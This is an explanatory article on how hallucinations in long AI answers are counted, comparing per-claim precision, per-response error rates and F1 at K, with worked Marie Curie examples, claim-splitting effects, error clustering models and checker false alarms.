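# Counting errors in AI answers: false claims, flawed responses and F1 at K

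## Claims, responses and three ways to count errors

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements when they answer questions. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and an error rate measures how often they occur. When each question has one short right answer, an evaluator can ask a thousand questions and count the wrong replies. Long answers are harder to score because they can mix true and false statements. A biography of a scientist might give her birthplace correctly, get the year of a prize wrong and include ten more correct details. One evaluator will count that as a wrong answer and another as one wrong statement in twelve, so they will publish very different error rates for the same system.

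Both ways of counting are in use, along with a third measure that reflects how much a system covers as well as how accurate it is. All three are based on claims, which are found and checked in much the same way.

### What a claim is

A claim is a short statement from a response that a checker can mark true or false on its own. Other names for it include atomic fact, atomic claim and subclaim. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 claims in each sentence ChatGPT wrote, which is one reason to check claims rather than whole sentences.

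Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" as an example. A good split has two claims, that the American flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. It leaves out "iconic" because nobody can look that up. A poor split has the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, which keeps the opinion and loses both numbers. If the model had written 12 stripes instead of 13, one of the two claims in the good split would be false. The mistake would not appear in the poor split, because the flag does have numerous stripes.

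Some definitions of a claim are stricter than others. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that a claim can't be divided further without losing meaning, is faithful to the original text, is verifiable, and can be judged without the sentences around it. It counts a claim as verifiable only if it is worth verifying, which excludes common knowledge as well as opinion. Many checkers don't require claims to be worth verifying.

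Indivisibility is the most difficult property to apply. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim per state, then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They saw no clear point at which to stop, noted that earlier work had found no consistent benefit from finer splitting, and left indivisibility out of their criteria.

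A claim can also be too small to check. *Molecular Facts* (2024) argues for rewriting each claim so that it identifies its people and events uniquely, while adding as little as possible. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the source sentence is about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. If splitting reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim could be marked false because a search found Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, even though the response was correct.

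### Splitting and checking

Doing this work by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators now leave most of it to language models. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. One model writes out the checkable claims in each sentence of the response, a step researchers call decomposition. A search step then queries Wikipedia or the web for each claim and returns a few snippets. Another model reads the claim next to its snippets and labels it supported or not supported, and the evaluator adds up the labels.

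OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, contains the full instructions for one such checker. OpenAI gave its o3 model the user's question and the response, and asked it to list the response's factual claims. The worked example in the instructions is a two-sentence answer to a question about who Barack Obama is. The first sentence becomes four claims: that he is an American politician, that he is an attorney, that he was the 44th president, and that he held the office from 2009 to 2017. The second yields two more, about his party and his being the first African American president. OpenAI also told the model to write each claim as a self-contained sentence, list a repeated claim only once, skip anything imaginative, such as the events of a short story, and leave out claims irrelevant to the question. It warned the model that a long response could produce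 up to 100 claims.

o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, this time with a web browser. It could run up to three searches per claim and had to answer true, false or unsure, with its evidence. To guard against bad splitting, OpenAI added a rule that the checker should not count an error if the evidence contradicts the claim as listed but not the response. Under that rule, the John Smith claim should not count as an error.

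Checkers use different labels, so they differ in what they count as an error. Some use two labels, and OpenAI's uses three. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and treats only supported claims as good. However, an unsupported claim can still be true. Metropolitansky and Larson recorded a claim as not supported when a search found nothing, so a true but obscure detail would have received the same label as an invented one. "False claim" therefore has to cover both claims that the checker marks as wrong and claims for which it finds no support, and an evaluator should state which of these the count includes.

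The choice of splitter has a large effect on the number of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that draws on web search. All four methods used GPT-4o but differed in their instructions and procedure. After duplicates were removed, VeriScore had produced 7,475 claims, or about 19 per answer, and DnD had produced 29,036, or about 73 per answer. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, produced 12,533, and SAFE, an automatic checker that looks claims up through Google, produced 24,185.

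Much of the gap comes from what each method counts as checkable. DnD and SAFE extracted claims from more than 96% of the sentences and VeriScore from 40%, while human annotators found something checkable in 63% of a slightly smaller sample. DnD also split sentences into more claims, 4.6 per sentence against VeriScore's 2.9. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the text they came from, against 1% for VeriScore and Claimify. In one case the answer mentioned the Curiosity rover and the extracted claim called it NASA's, which is true but was not in the answer.

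A count such as "ten claims, two of them false" thus depends on both the answer and the splitter. *DecMetrics* (2025) concludes that two models that split the same text into different numbers of claims will give it different scores. If a response gave the wrong year for the end of Obama's presidency in the example sentence, an evaluator who checked the sentence whole would record one false statement out of one, while an evaluator who split it would record one out of four. Error rates from two laboratories with different splitters are not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

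The checking step makes mistakes too. OpenAI ran a checker of this kind on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. When it compared the checker with human judges, the two agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and reported that the checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may well be right, but OpenAI was reviewing its own tool. Because the checker and the judges disagreed on a quarter of the claims, small differences between systems deserve some caution.

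### Three figures from the same labels

Once every claim has a label, an evaluator still has to turn the labels into a number.

The false-claim share is the proportion of checked claims that are false. Many papers report its complement, per-claim precision, which is the proportion that are true.

The per-response error rate is the proportion of responses that contain at least one false claim. A response with ten false claims counts the same as a response with one. Some evaluators count only serious mistakes. In the GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI reported the share of responses with at least one major factual error alongside the error rate per claim.

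F1 at K is a score that combines per-claim precision with a measure of coverage, and higher is better. To measure coverage, the evaluator chooses K, the number of true claims a reader is assumed to want, and checks how close the response came to supplying that many. A response scores well only if most of its claims are true and it contains enough true claims.

Developers publish such numbers in their safety reports and advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, a launch post from September 2026, has a factuality heading between those for professional work and coding, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on hallucinations. Buyers compare the numbers across models and companies. If one company quotes a rate per claim and another a rate per response, the two numbers look alike but can't be meaningfully compared.

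Sometimes all the measures of error move in the same direction. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures the company ran. The update also shortened the answers, by about 12% on OpenAI's set of health questions. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart and gave no figures in the text. When some measures improve and others get worse, whether an update looks like an improvement depends on which measure is published.

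The choice between counting claims and counting responses would matter more under proposals to certify AI systems as truthful, because a certificate requires a limit on errors, and that limit must specify what is being counted. A system whose answers contain dozens of claims could meet a limit of one false claim in a hundred and still far exceed the similar-sounding limit of one flawed response in a hundred.

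### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks four systems who Marie Curie was. The answers are invented, and the counts are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

The ordinary answer has 10 claims, of which 2 are false. The padded answer has the same 10 claims, including the 2 errors, plus 10 obvious truths, such as that Curie was a person and that she was born. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times can get a perfect score from a checker. The terse answer has 2 true claims, perhaps that Curie was a physicist and that she won a Nobel Prize. The full answer has 30 informative claims, of which 3 are false.

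| Answer | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Terse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Full | 30 | 27 | 3 |

Hardly anyone would pick the padded answer over the ordinary one, since it has the same information and the same mistakes and takes longer to read. The choice among the others depends on the reader. A student preparing a talk would probably take the full answer, accepting one more error than in the ordinary answer in return for 19 more true claims. Someone who plans to copy a line onto a museum label without checking it might be better off with the terse answer, which leaves out nearly everything about Curie's life but has no errors. Neither reader would have the table, so the student would have to look up the full answer's 27 true and 3 false statements to tell them apart.

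## The share of claims that are false

Per-claim precision is a single division:

precision = true claims ÷ all checked claims

The ordinary answer about Marie Curie has 8 true claims out of 10, so its precision is 80% and its false-claim share is 20%. Precision is 90% for the padded answer (18 out of 20), 100% for the terse answer (2 out of 2) and 90% for the full answer (27 out of 30).

The terse answer ranks first on this measure, and the padded answer ties with the full one. Adding ten obvious truths to the ordinary answer halves its share of false claims but leaves both of its errors in place. Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to fix this weakness.

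### Where the measure comes from

Most versions of this measure are based on FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. Their scores are for systems that are long out of date, but later evaluators kept the procedure.

Min and colleagues asked OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, for a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. PerplexityAI searches the web before it answers. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and hired annotators corrected it. A second group of annotators compared every claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

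A system's FActScore is the share of supported claims in each response, averaged over all responses except those in which it declined to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for support for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found it for 3.

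The FActScore paper also reports that an automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but only with the best checker for each system. The checker that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The project's code page, reproduced on uithub, recommends two checkers that rank twelve models in nearly the same order but give different scores. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with one and 59.9% with the other. A FActScore is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

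Min and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that a system could score higher by writing fewer facts, and they advised evaluators to publish the average number of facts and the share of refusals beside the score. They later added a length penalty to their software. The default setting is 10, according to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, so an answer with fewer than 10 claims, or about two sentences, loses part of its score.

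The release note, which the software-tracking service Safety CLI reproduces, compares the penalty to the one in BLEU, an older score for machine translation. BLEU multiplies a short text's score by exp(1 − r/c), where c is the text's length and r is the length it should have reached. If FActScore's penalty has the same form, the terse Curie answer would drop from 100% to about 2%. The software returns the score both with and without the penalty, so two researchers could publish very different FActScores for the same short answers.

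### Pooling claims or averaging responses

An evaluator can calculate the share of false claims across many responses in two ways. Pooling divides the total number of false claims by the total number of claims. Averaging calculates the share for each response and then takes the mean.

Suppose a system writes one response with 2 claims, none of them false, and another with 98 claims, 10 of them false. The pooled rate is 10 false claims out of 100, or 10%. The averaged rate is the mean of 0% and 10.2%, or 5.1%. The averaged rate can also be the higher one. If 1 of the 2 claims in the short response were false and the long response had no errors, the pooled rate would be 1% and the averaged rate 25%.

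The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all the system's responses is false, so long responses affect it most. The averaged rate is the mean of each response's share of false claims, so a two-claim reply counts as much as an essay. It suits an evaluator who cares about the typical response, but it is noisy when many responses are short, because a single error makes half of a two-claim reply's claims false. It also needs a rule for responses with no claims, because their share of false claims is zero divided by zero.

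If accuracy didn't vary with answer length, the pooled false-claim share would be about the same as the average of each answer's share. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three systems. If longer answers are less accurate for that reason, the pooled share will tend to be higher than the average.

Papers aren't always clear about which rate they mean. Min and colleagues define FActScore as an average over responses. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes a model's score as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts generated. Read literally, that is the pooled rate.

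### Which claims count

The denominator is all checked claims, and evaluators differ over which claims to check. FActScore includes irrelevant claims in the total. When one system answered a question about John Estes by describing an actor called William Estes, annotators marked all four claims about the actor irrelevant, and each lowered the score as much as a false claim would. PerplexityAI often copied off-topic search results, and irrelevant claims lowered its score more than unsupported ones did. Without irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85% instead of 71.5%, and ChatGPT's about 65% instead of 58.3%.

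Biographies suit this kind of scoring because almost every sentence in them can be looked up. Many other answers mix facts with analogies, advice and opinion. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, so a comparison like this can be treated as a factual claim that no search will support, which lowers the answer's score.

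VeriScore, the measure Song and colleagues proposed, counts only verifiable claims. Each must describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place a checker needs to identify it. The splitter leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

How much this rule removes depends on the text. In GPT-4's responses, Song and colleagues found about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.9 in replies to ordinary user requests and 0.03 in short stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences and about one verifiable claim, and the precision of a response with one claim can only be 0% or 100%.

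To test the splitter, Song and colleagues showed three raters the claim lists that VeriScore and SAFE produced for 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments. But the test favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore removes, and because Song and colleagues had left out the SAFE step that discards irrelevant claims, to save time and money.

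The numerator also depends on which claims count as false. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The results didn't settle the rest, some of which were too vague to check. Others joined two facts that no search result mentioned together. A later example of this kind was the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the unsettled claims under the label "unsupported". The false-claim share of the sample is 45% if all unsupported claims count as false and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do.

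Researchers still use this rule. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster measure that adopts VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. The final score in both VeriScore and the 2026 study is F1 at K, which combines precision with recall.

### How splitting changes the score

Even when evaluators agree about which content counts, a poor split can hide a mistake, as in the flag example. The scoring guide for splitters in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses the example sentence "James was born in 1998". Its good split keeps the sentence as one claim, while its bad split produces "James was born" and "1998 exists". If James was born in 1997, the good split gives a precision of 0% and the bad split gives 100%.

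A splitter can also cause one mistake to be counted several times. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) examines a sentence by GPT-4 about the degrees the mathematician John Nash earned at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. FActScore's splitter often repeated an earlier claim and added a detail to it. If three of the claims named the institute and the institute were wrong, one mistake by the model would produce three false claims.

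Coarse splitting can hide mistakes too. One example in *CREDENCE* (2026) is the claim that APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, increases the production of one protein, alters another and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence contradicts the last part, but the automatic checker marked the whole claim as supported. After the splitter divided the claim into three, the checker accepted the first two parts and rejected the third, so precision fell from 100% to 67%.

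Because these effects differ in direction, finer splitting might raise or lower a score. Wanner and colleagues measured the overall effect on 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of the 12 models in FActScore's automatic evaluation. They split each biography in seven ways and used the same checker throughout. Six methods asked a language model to list the claims, with different instructions and examples. The seventh used PredPatt, a program that extracts claims from a sentence's grammar, and needed a language model only to tidy the wording.

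| Splitter | Claims per biography | Per-claim precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with examples in the style of Bertrand Russell | 43.5 | 33.0% |

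The coarsest and finest splitters gave the same average precision, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. Apart from PredPatt, all the scores lie within 2.3 points of each other. PredPatt scored 11 points lower than FActScore's prompt, though it found about as many claims. About 14% of PredPatt's claims, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", did not follow from the original sentence. Removing these claims raised its score only to 27.6%, so they explain a small part of the gap. Wanner and colleagues suspect that PredPatt also produced statements that Wikipedia would have no reason to include, such as "Rights are civil".

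Individual models' precision varied more with the splitter than the average did. GPT-4's precision ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% across the six language-model splitters. InstructGPT scored higher than Alpaca 65B, an open model, with the coarsest splitter (43.2% to 42.8%) but lower with the finest (40.1% to 44.0%). A lead of three or four points between two systems may therefore come from the splitter.

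Wanner and colleagues prefer the splitter that produces the most claims that follow from the original text, not the one that gives the highest precision. In their comparison, this was the splitter that divided the text most finely. They had written its examples using Russell's theory that an atomic fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between things. Counting claims is a doubtful test of quality, though, since a splitter could raise the count by repeating a fact in slightly different words.

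Another approach keeps the small claims but gives the checker more context. In one version of the fact-checking method in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), the checker rechecks each small claim alongside the full original claim. This would help with a fragment like the John Smith claim, but it would not remove trivial claims from the denominator.

### What the figure does well

Per-claim precision uses all the information in a long answer. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its claims supported and one with 10%. A scorer who required every claim to be right would give both zero. Checking each claim also produces more data. ChatGPT answered about 157 of the 183 biography requests, and those answers yielded more than 5,000 labelled claims. The labels aren't independent, because an early mistake can lead to others, but they still give much more information than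 157 right-or-wrong verdicts.

The figure also makes answers of different lengths comparable. In the automatic evaluation, GPT-4 wrote about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37, with nearly equal precision (73.1% and 71.6% with the first checker). Counting unsupported claims per biography would have made GPT-4 look much worse (about 16 against ChatGPT's 11), mainly because it wrote more.

Finally, the labels show which sentences in an answer need fixing, which an overall verdict on the response does not. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct its own biographies using Wikipedia passages, with and without human labels for each claim. The labels raised the overlap between its corrections and those of human editors from 16.8 to 28.3 on a 100-point scale. ChatGPT left a sentence unchanged or reported that it had no errors 37.3% of the time without labels and 3.9% of the time with them.

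However, every claim counts equally, whether it answers the question or adds a detail. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took responses to 6,733 questions and had a language model change the most important fact in each. For example, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The responses had between 22 and 29 claims on average, and the changes lowered their FActScores by only about 5% to 7%.

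## The chance that a response contains any error

Of the four answers about Marie Curie, only the terse one has no false claims, so the other three are flawed. If one system had written all four, its per-response error rate would be 75%, while its pooled false-claim share would be 7 out of 62, or 11%.

### The formula that links the two rates

Suppose every claim has the same probability p of being false, and an error in one claim makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − p. Two claims are both true with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n claims are all true with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the response is flawed:

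per-response error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Claims per response | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

When the chance that a response contains any error is low, it is close to n × p, so a response twice as long is about twice as likely to contain an error. As n × p grows, the chance levels off towards 100%.

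The formula can also be used to find the false-claim share needed to meet a target. A regulator who wanted at most one flawed response in 100, from a system that writes 50 claims per response, would have to require a false-claim share of no more than about 0.02%, or one false claim in 5,000.

### Why independence fails

When 5% of claims are false, the share of responses with at least one error depends on how the false claims are distributed. For example, 100 responses with 20 claims each would contain 100 false claims. If these errors fall independently, about 64 responses will have at least one. If they all fall in 10 responses, with 10 errors in each, the per-response error rate is 10%. The rate could be as low as 5%, if every claim in five responses were false, or as high as 100%, if every response had exactly one error.

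A different formula holds however the errors fall, because it only counts the same false claims in two ways:

per-response error rate = claims per response × pooled false-claim share ÷ false claims per flawed response

Responses in the example contain one false claim on average. If errors are independent, flawed responses average about 1.6 false claims each, so 64% of responses are flawed. If the errors all fall in 10% of responses, flawed responses average 10 false claims each. For the same false-claim share, fewer responses are flawed when each flawed response has more errors.

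Differences in difficulty can raise or lower the share of flawed responses. If every response has 19 claims that are never false and one that is false a fifth of the time, 1% of claims are false and 20% of responses are flawed, slightly more than the 18.2% in the table. If some responses cover much harder subjects than others, errors cluster in those responses and fewer responses are flawed.

### A model for the cases in between

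A beta-binomial model describes cases between independent errors and complete bunching. It gives each response its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Each claim in the response is then false with that probability, independently of the others. The model's two parameters are the average error probability p and the intra-response correlation ρ, which measures how strongly claims in the same response tend to be true or false together. When ρ = 0, every response has the same error probability and the simple formula applies. When ρ = 1, each response is either entirely true or entirely false.

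In this model, a run of true claims is evidence that the response is a good one. If all the claims before claim number k are true, the chance that claim k is false is

p(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + (k − 2)ρ)

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the first claim has a 5% chance of being false, but the twentieth has only a 1.6% chance if the previous 19 are true. Multiplying together the chances that each claim is true gives the chance of a clean response. For 20 claims and p = 5%, the results are:

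| Intra-response correlation | Per-response error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation between errors in the same response greatly lowers the share of responses with any error, but the correlation alone doesn't determine that share. When all errors fall in one response in ten, the correlation is 0.47, and a beta-binomial model with that correlation gives a share of nearly 18% instead of 10%. An evaluator who has the responses should count the flawed ones and use the model only for predictions, such as what would happen if answers became longer.

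### How much errors cluster in practice

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives enough detail to test the formula. The study covered eight systems that search a legal text before answering. Each combined one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four language models. The questions were about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. A claim counted as false if the evidence contradicted it or didn't settle it.

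For each system, Das and colleagues reported how many answers had no false claims, one, two and so on. Adding these up gives the pooled false-claim share, and the formula then gives the rate that independent errors would produce. Five of the 16 combinations of system and law are:

| System and law | Claims per answer | Pooled false-claim share | Rate if errors were independent | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
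| E5 and GPT-4, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.2% | 20% | 20% |
| BM25 and GPT-4, GDPR | 13.5 | 3.1% | 35% | 31% |
| BM25 and GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.9% | 29% | 20% |
| E5 and GPT-5, GDPR | 9.5 | 6.9% | 49% | 36% |
| BM25 and Mixtral, civil code | 6.4 | 14.2% | 63% | 41% |

The observed rate is below the formula's in all 16 combinations, though the difference is negligible for E5 and GPT-4 on the GDPR. Matching the observed rates with a beta-binomial model requires a correlation of about 0.07 for BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR and about 0.3 for BM25 and Mixtral on the civil code. Both figures are probably a little high, because the model assumes all a system's answers are the same length.

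The two rates can also rank these systems differently. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-4 made more than twice as many claims per answer as E5 with Mixtral. It had a lower average false-claim share (2.9% against 4.7%) but a higher per-response error rate (30.9% against 21.5%).

A similar gap appears in older results on a broader set of topics. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models for a paragraph on each of about 7,900 people, places, products and other subjects from real chatbot conversations. On the subjects that the five strongest models all answered, 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims had support, but every claim was right in 39.7% of its responses. GPT-4o made about 27 claims per response, so if its errors were independent, about 26% of its responses would have been entirely right.

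Errors can cluster even when most flawed responses contain only one. Across the eight legal systems, 61% of the flawed answers had exactly one false claim. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports that only 22.1% of the flawed responses in a collection of Arabic answers had more than one error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of questions about a set of documents, found more clustering. Its flawed responses averaged 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, but only 12 of the study's 40 responses were flawed, including just two from NotebookLM.

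### Hard subjects and snowballing

Errors can cluster in a response because the whole subject is hard for the model. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT had lower precision on obscure people, which is enough to produce clustering even if no mistake leads to another.

Errors can also cluster in a response because a model builds on its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got wrong, and the models then defended their answers with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so the models had enough knowledge to avoid many of the errors they made in support of their earlier answers.

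Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one false claim follows another in long answers from small open models. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model in that comparison, 23% of the claims that followed a true claim were false, compared with 65% of those that followed a false one. Hard subjects explain part of this gap, since the figures were 29% and 50% among responses with both true and false claims. These responses also vary in difficulty, so some of the remaining gap may not come from one error leading to another.

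Chakrabarti also used a larger model to intervene after a false claim. It steered the smaller model away from words to which the two gave unusually different probabilities, and stopped when the next claim began. This prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have come next. The result is better evidence of a causal effect than the raw percentages, though the larger model may also have contributed some knowledge. An automatic checker supplied all the labels, and Chakrabarti did not compare them with human judgments.

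Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found much weaker effects in GPT-4o's biographies. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. They also planted mistakes in the opening sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o write the rest. Precision in the next sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but across all sentences after the first it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

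These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of a biography doesn't depend on the exact date of birth, while an explanation of a wrong answer depends on that answer throughout. The correlation in the GPT-4o study compares each claim with the average for its own response, so it can't detect the clustering that arises when some responses are worse than others from the start.

Snowballing may matter more for agents, which search, plan and write over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced later errors back to the earlier ones they relied on. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came early in the process.

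### The effect of answer length

Variation in length lowers the share of responses that contain an error if the average number of claims and the share of false claims stay the same. Suppose 5% of claims are false and errors are independent. If every response has 20 claims, 64% of responses contain an error. If half have 5 claims and half have 35, the rates are 23% and 83%, which average 53%. Adding 15 claims to a response raises its chance of containing an error by less than removing 15 lowers it, because most responses with 20 claims already contain one.

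The false-claim share may also change with length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that when they raised the requested length of GPT-4o's biographies from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. For subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. In one test, precision was 2 to 3 points higher when they asked for 400 words split between two parts of a person's life than when they asked for 400 words about one part.

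A small fall in precision has a large effect on how many long responses contain an error. Suppose responses make 15 claims per 100 words and errors are independent. At 98.1% precision, 25% of 100-word responses and 76% of 500-word responses would contain at least one error. At 96.9% precision, the figure for 500-word responses would be 91%.

Not every study finds that later claims are worse. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of responses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from Mistral, an open model, tended to be longer than right ones. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a model might write more because it has no clear answer.

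The claim that long outputs are bound to fail rests on the same formula. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a model with a 1% chance of error at each token (a word or part of a word) gets 100 tokens right only 37% of the time. The paper argues that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. If claims behave the same way, doubling the length of a response will less than double the number of risky claims, and the formula will overstate how much extra length raises the chance of an error. GPT-4o's precision falls in long biographies, which suggests that the formula understates the effect for that kind of text.

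### Counting only major errors

Counting only major errors lowers the share of responses that count as flawed. If 5% of claims are false and one false claim in five is major, 1% of claims are major errors. With 20 claims per response and independent errors, 64% of responses contain at least one error and 18% contain a major one.

The drawback is that evaluators may disagree about what counts as major. Readers also need to check that both published rates count the same kinds of errors. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counted minor and major errors in the per-claim rate but only major ones in the per-response rate, so the formula can't convert one into the other.

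Counting only contradicted claims can also lower the per-response rate. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, Das and colleagues found a rate of 36.2% when they counted all unsupported claims and 5.3% when they counted only contradicted ones. The contradicted-only rates need some care because in 5 of the 16 combinations they are higher than the rates for all unsupported claims, which should be impossible if every contradicted claim also counts as unsupported.

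### False alarms from the checker

A checker's mistakes add up over a long response, just as the model's do. Suppose a system writes 50 claims per response, all of them true, and the checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims. The measured false-claim share is 1%, close to the true value of 0%, but the measured per-response error rate is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

Now suppose that 1% of the system's claims are false and the checker catches them all. With the false alarms, the checker flags about 2% of claims. If errors and false alarms are independent, the measured per-response rate is 63%, while the true rate is 39.5%. Missed errors make the measured rate too low. If the checker caught only half of the false claims and raised no false alarms, the measured rate would be 22%.

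A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. When Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed the claims that their checker had marked unsupported for 50 subjects, between 19% (for GPT-4o) and 27% were not mistakes, depending on the model. Since the checker marked about 5% of GPT-4o's claims as unsupported, roughly 1% of all its claims were false alarms. If these occurred at random, almost a quarter of its fully correct responses would have been wrongly counted as containing an error, and the true share of fully correct responses could have been around 50% instead of the measured 40%.

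The problem can be worse in specialised subjects. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 items flagged as errors found that 284 were real errors and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Of the items flagged in all four of the study's set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

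Running the same checker several times is a weaker safeguard, since a model that misjudges a claim once will often misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated judgments to estimate how often a model wrongly accepts an item. When the analysis treated the judgments as independent, its intervals missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. When it used a beta-binomial model to allow for correlation, the intervals included that value in 31 of them. A person who rechecks only the flagged claims can remove false alarms but will not find the errors the checker missed.

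### The case for and against the figure

The per-response error rate suits readers who rely on an answer as a whole. Suppose a patient asks how to take a medicine and gets an answer with 20 claims, only one of which is false, but that one gives the wrong dose. Per-claim precision is 95%, but the answer is still dangerous. The cardiology audit suggests that such mistakes are common. Of the 59 errors that experts confirmed, two thirds had a wrong numerical threshold or misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. A reader could easily miss these errors because they may change only a number or a word.

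The figure also shows how often a reader will receive a response that needs correcting. It is easy to turn into a guarantee, and conformal methods can aim to keep it below a chosen limit by deleting doubtful claims.

The main objection is that the figure doesn't reflect how bad a flawed response is. The full answer about Curie, with 27 true claims and 3 false ones, counts the same as an answer with 30 false claims. A wrong middle name also counts the same as a wrong dose, unless the evaluator separates major errors from minor ones.

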